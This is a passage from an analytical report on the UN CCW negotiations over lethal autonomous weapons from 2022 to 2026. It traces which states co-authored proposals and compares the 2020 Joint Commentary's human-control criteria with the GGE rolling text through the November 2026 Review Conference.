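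By 2022, the nine states were no longer writing as one group. Argentina and others' *Working paper* (2022) had at least 20 authors, including Austria, Belgium, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. Germany instead wrote a paper with Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The UN's disarmament research institute included this second paper in its comparison of states' proposals (UNIDIR, 2023).

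The German group backed a two-tier approach that would prohibit weapons operating completely outside human control and regulate the rest. The 2020 criteria are useful for both tiers. If nobody can limit, supervise or stop a weapon, it falls under the prohibition. For weapons that people can control, the criteria suggest what the regulations should require.

In 2024, Germany and Luxembourg wrote a paper with France and four other European states, while Austria wrote one alone. Germany also worked with Ireland, Mexico and three others on bias in autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In 2025, Germany and Luxembourg wrote a paper on the "human element" with nine other European states, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

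A more stable group formed at the UN General Assembly, where decisions do not require consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were main sponsors of the 2024 draft resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* and of the 2025 draft with the same title.

| Joint text | How many of the nine | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Submission of June 2021 | 7 | Belgium, Germany |
| Working paper of 2022 | 7 | Brazil, Germany |
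| General Assembly drafts of 2024 and 2025 (main sponsors) | 6 | Chile, Germany, Luxembourg |
| Statement of September 2025 | 9 | None |
| Proposal of October 2026 for a new protocol | 6 | Chile, Germany, Luxembourg |

Only Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand took part in all of them. The nine came back together only in a much larger group.

### The rolling text and the 2020 criteria

In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the GGE a more concrete mandate, which was to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group could now draft provisions without deciding whether they would end up in a treaty. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a rolling text at the second session of 2024 and revised it as the talks went on.

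The 18 December 2025 version of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025) follows a two-tier pattern. It prohibits the use of LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, including where people cannot anticipate and limit a weapon's effects as the law requires. For other LAWS, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it. The whole text was provisional, on the understanding that no part had reached consensus until all of it had.

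| 2020 criterion | Draft of December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of place and time, so that decisions made in planning still hold during the attack | Limits on duration, area, types of target and number of engagements; a defined perimeter | Kept and extended |
| People can supervise the weapon | No separate measure | Dropped |
| People can interrupt or deactivate autonomous functions | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism | Weakened |
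| No redefinition of the mission without human validation | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning | Kept, with a threshold |
| Reliability and predictability in identifying, selecting and engaging targets | Effects that people can anticipate and control; testing to establish what the weapon can and cannot do | Partly kept, without either term |
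| Martens Clause | The clause in full | Kept |

The Joint Commentary's limits on place and time reappear most fully in the draft. The Joint Commentary left "adequate" undefined, and the draft gives no figures either, but it adds a cap on how many times a weapon may engage autonomously. This closes a gap, because a munition confined to a small area for ten minutes could still do great damage if it were one of a hundred or could fire repeatedly.

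The words "and/or" do more to weaken the power to stop an attack. Suppose the munition in the radar example loses its link at 9:45 and self-destructs when its time runs out at 10:10. The army appears to have met this measure of the December draft, even though nobody could have stopped a strike during the last 25 minutes. Minor's warning against treating a self-destruct mechanism as control applies here.

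The draft handles changes of mission better than the 2020 text in one respect. A broadly worded order could get around the 2020 text, but the draft refers to "mission parameters", which are more specific and would presumably include the type of target and the search area even if the order were simply to attack enemy forces. However, the draft forbids only "significant" changes and does not define the term. Switching from tanks to lorries would surely qualify, but following a tank into a village might not, although it could sharply increase the risk to civilians.

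The measures are also worded less strongly than the prohibitions. The draft uses "It is prohibited" for weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but only "should" for the measures through which states are to ensure human judgement and control. The 2020 concern with ethics reappears as "due regard for ethical considerations", which is vague enough that a government could claim to have met it after giving ethics very little thought.

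The draft also covers matters absent from the known passages of the Joint Commentary. Under the draft, for example, states should reduce both bias in data sets and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They should also give operators understandable interfaces, and they must have procedures for investigating incidents that may violate IHL.

### Other possible origins

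Several parts of the draft that resemble the Joint Commentary more likely come from other sources. The provisions on accountability repeat Guiding Principles (b) and (d) almost word for word. The Martens Clause follows the CCW's preamble. The statement that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines", is closest to the 2020 US commentary. The phrase "human judgement and control" combines "judgement", the term the United States preferred, with "control", the term used in the Joint Commentary.

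The ICRC and SIPRI also proposed limits on targets, place and time in their scheme of control measures, published in June 2020, about three months before the Joint Commentary. Gjorgjinski's April 2021 summary credited several delegations with similar ideas, and Brazil had called for supervision, intervention and deactivation in its own paper of August 2020. The rolling text could have drawn on any of these sources instead of the nine-state Joint Commentary.

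Outside organisations continued to comment on the drafts. Article 36, the group Moyes and Minor wrote for, circulated its views on the November 2024 version before the March 2025 session in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025). The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore a rule from earlier drafts that restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's concern is that other objects can stop being lawful targets between the decision and the strike. A bus carrying soldiers, for example, may be a lawful target in the morning but an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon arrives. The nine asked for limits of place and time with the same delay in mind, but the ICRC's proposed rule does not come from their commentary.

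The Joint Commentary's safeguard against a weapon redefining its mission is the provision most likely to have influenced later GGE work. It is more distinctive than a time limit, and Gjorgjinski's summary has no known direct equivalent. Germany and Luxembourg signed both the Joint Commentary and the 2025 paper on the human element, so they could have raised the idea in the later talks, but no known text shows that they did. In den Bosch described his first draft as a synthesis of states' proposals, their positions and the GGE's earlier work, and the December draft does not attribute its provisions to any state.

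### Forty-two states call the draft ready

On 5 September 2025 Brazil read the GGE a joint statement on behalf of 39 CCW parties and three observer states. Brazil had drafted it with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists all nine states that wrote the Joint Commentary among the 39. According to Automated Decision Research, the group called the May 2025 rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said it was ready to move towards negotiations within the CCW.

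This was a change for Germany, which is not known to have signed any call for negotiations in 2020, and a bigger one for France, which had called moves towards a treaty premature that year. Both were now prepared to negotiate "an instrument", though the statement did not require it to be legally binding.

The 42 states endorsed a draft that contained versions of some of the 2020 criteria, not the criteria themselves. A government could have signed because it liked the prohibitions or because it wanted the talks to move on. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025) repeated the endorsement in November for 44 states, again including all nine behind the Joint Commentary. By September 2026, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 supporters.

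### The last session of 2026

The GGE held its last meeting under this mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026, working from a July draft report that had moved closer to the Joint Commentary in one respect. According to the ICRC, the draft required a weapon's "identification, selection and engagement functions" to be adequately predictable and reliable. In 2020 the Joint Commentary had asked for "reliability and predictability in the identification, selection and engagement of targets". This is the closest match of wording in the record, although the draft already used "identify, select, and engage" to characterise LAWS.

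The requirement was apparently dropped before the week ended. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a report that American and Russian diplomats removed the "predictable and reliable" wording during the final 15 hours. IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026) adds that human review of targets selected by AI was also removed. Both accounts are second-hand, and the report Yu relays relied on anonymous sources, but Austria publicly confirmed part of the story the following week. In an unofficial transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate complained, without naming any country, that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

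The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the agreed elements still required control and human judgement and specified how people should exercise them. He called the outcome a "monumental result". Austria found it well below its expectations but wanted to use it as the basis for negotiations, as did Human Rights Watch in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

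Russia's statement at the same meeting illustrates that states can agree on the term "human control" without agreeing on what it requires. Its delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but said that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. The 2020 criteria were meant to describe those forms in a way that others could check. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said during the GGE session that it could accept the elements only on the understanding that they created no new legal obligations.

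### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, now joined by Panama, proposed negotiating a protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, a newsletter article for the advocacy group Lex International, that the proposal called for 25 days of talks over three sessions, ending with a draft protocol. The proposal relied on the elements agreed in September and contained no prohibitions or restrictions of its own, so anything the GGE had already dropped from the 2020 criteria would have needed new support.

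Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, then offered more time. His draft mandate of 23 October provided for 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Six days later, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the General Assembly, but a single objection could still block a decision in Geneva.

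The conference ended on Saturday 21 November, a day late. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The seven-country proposal to launch negotiations had failed. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".
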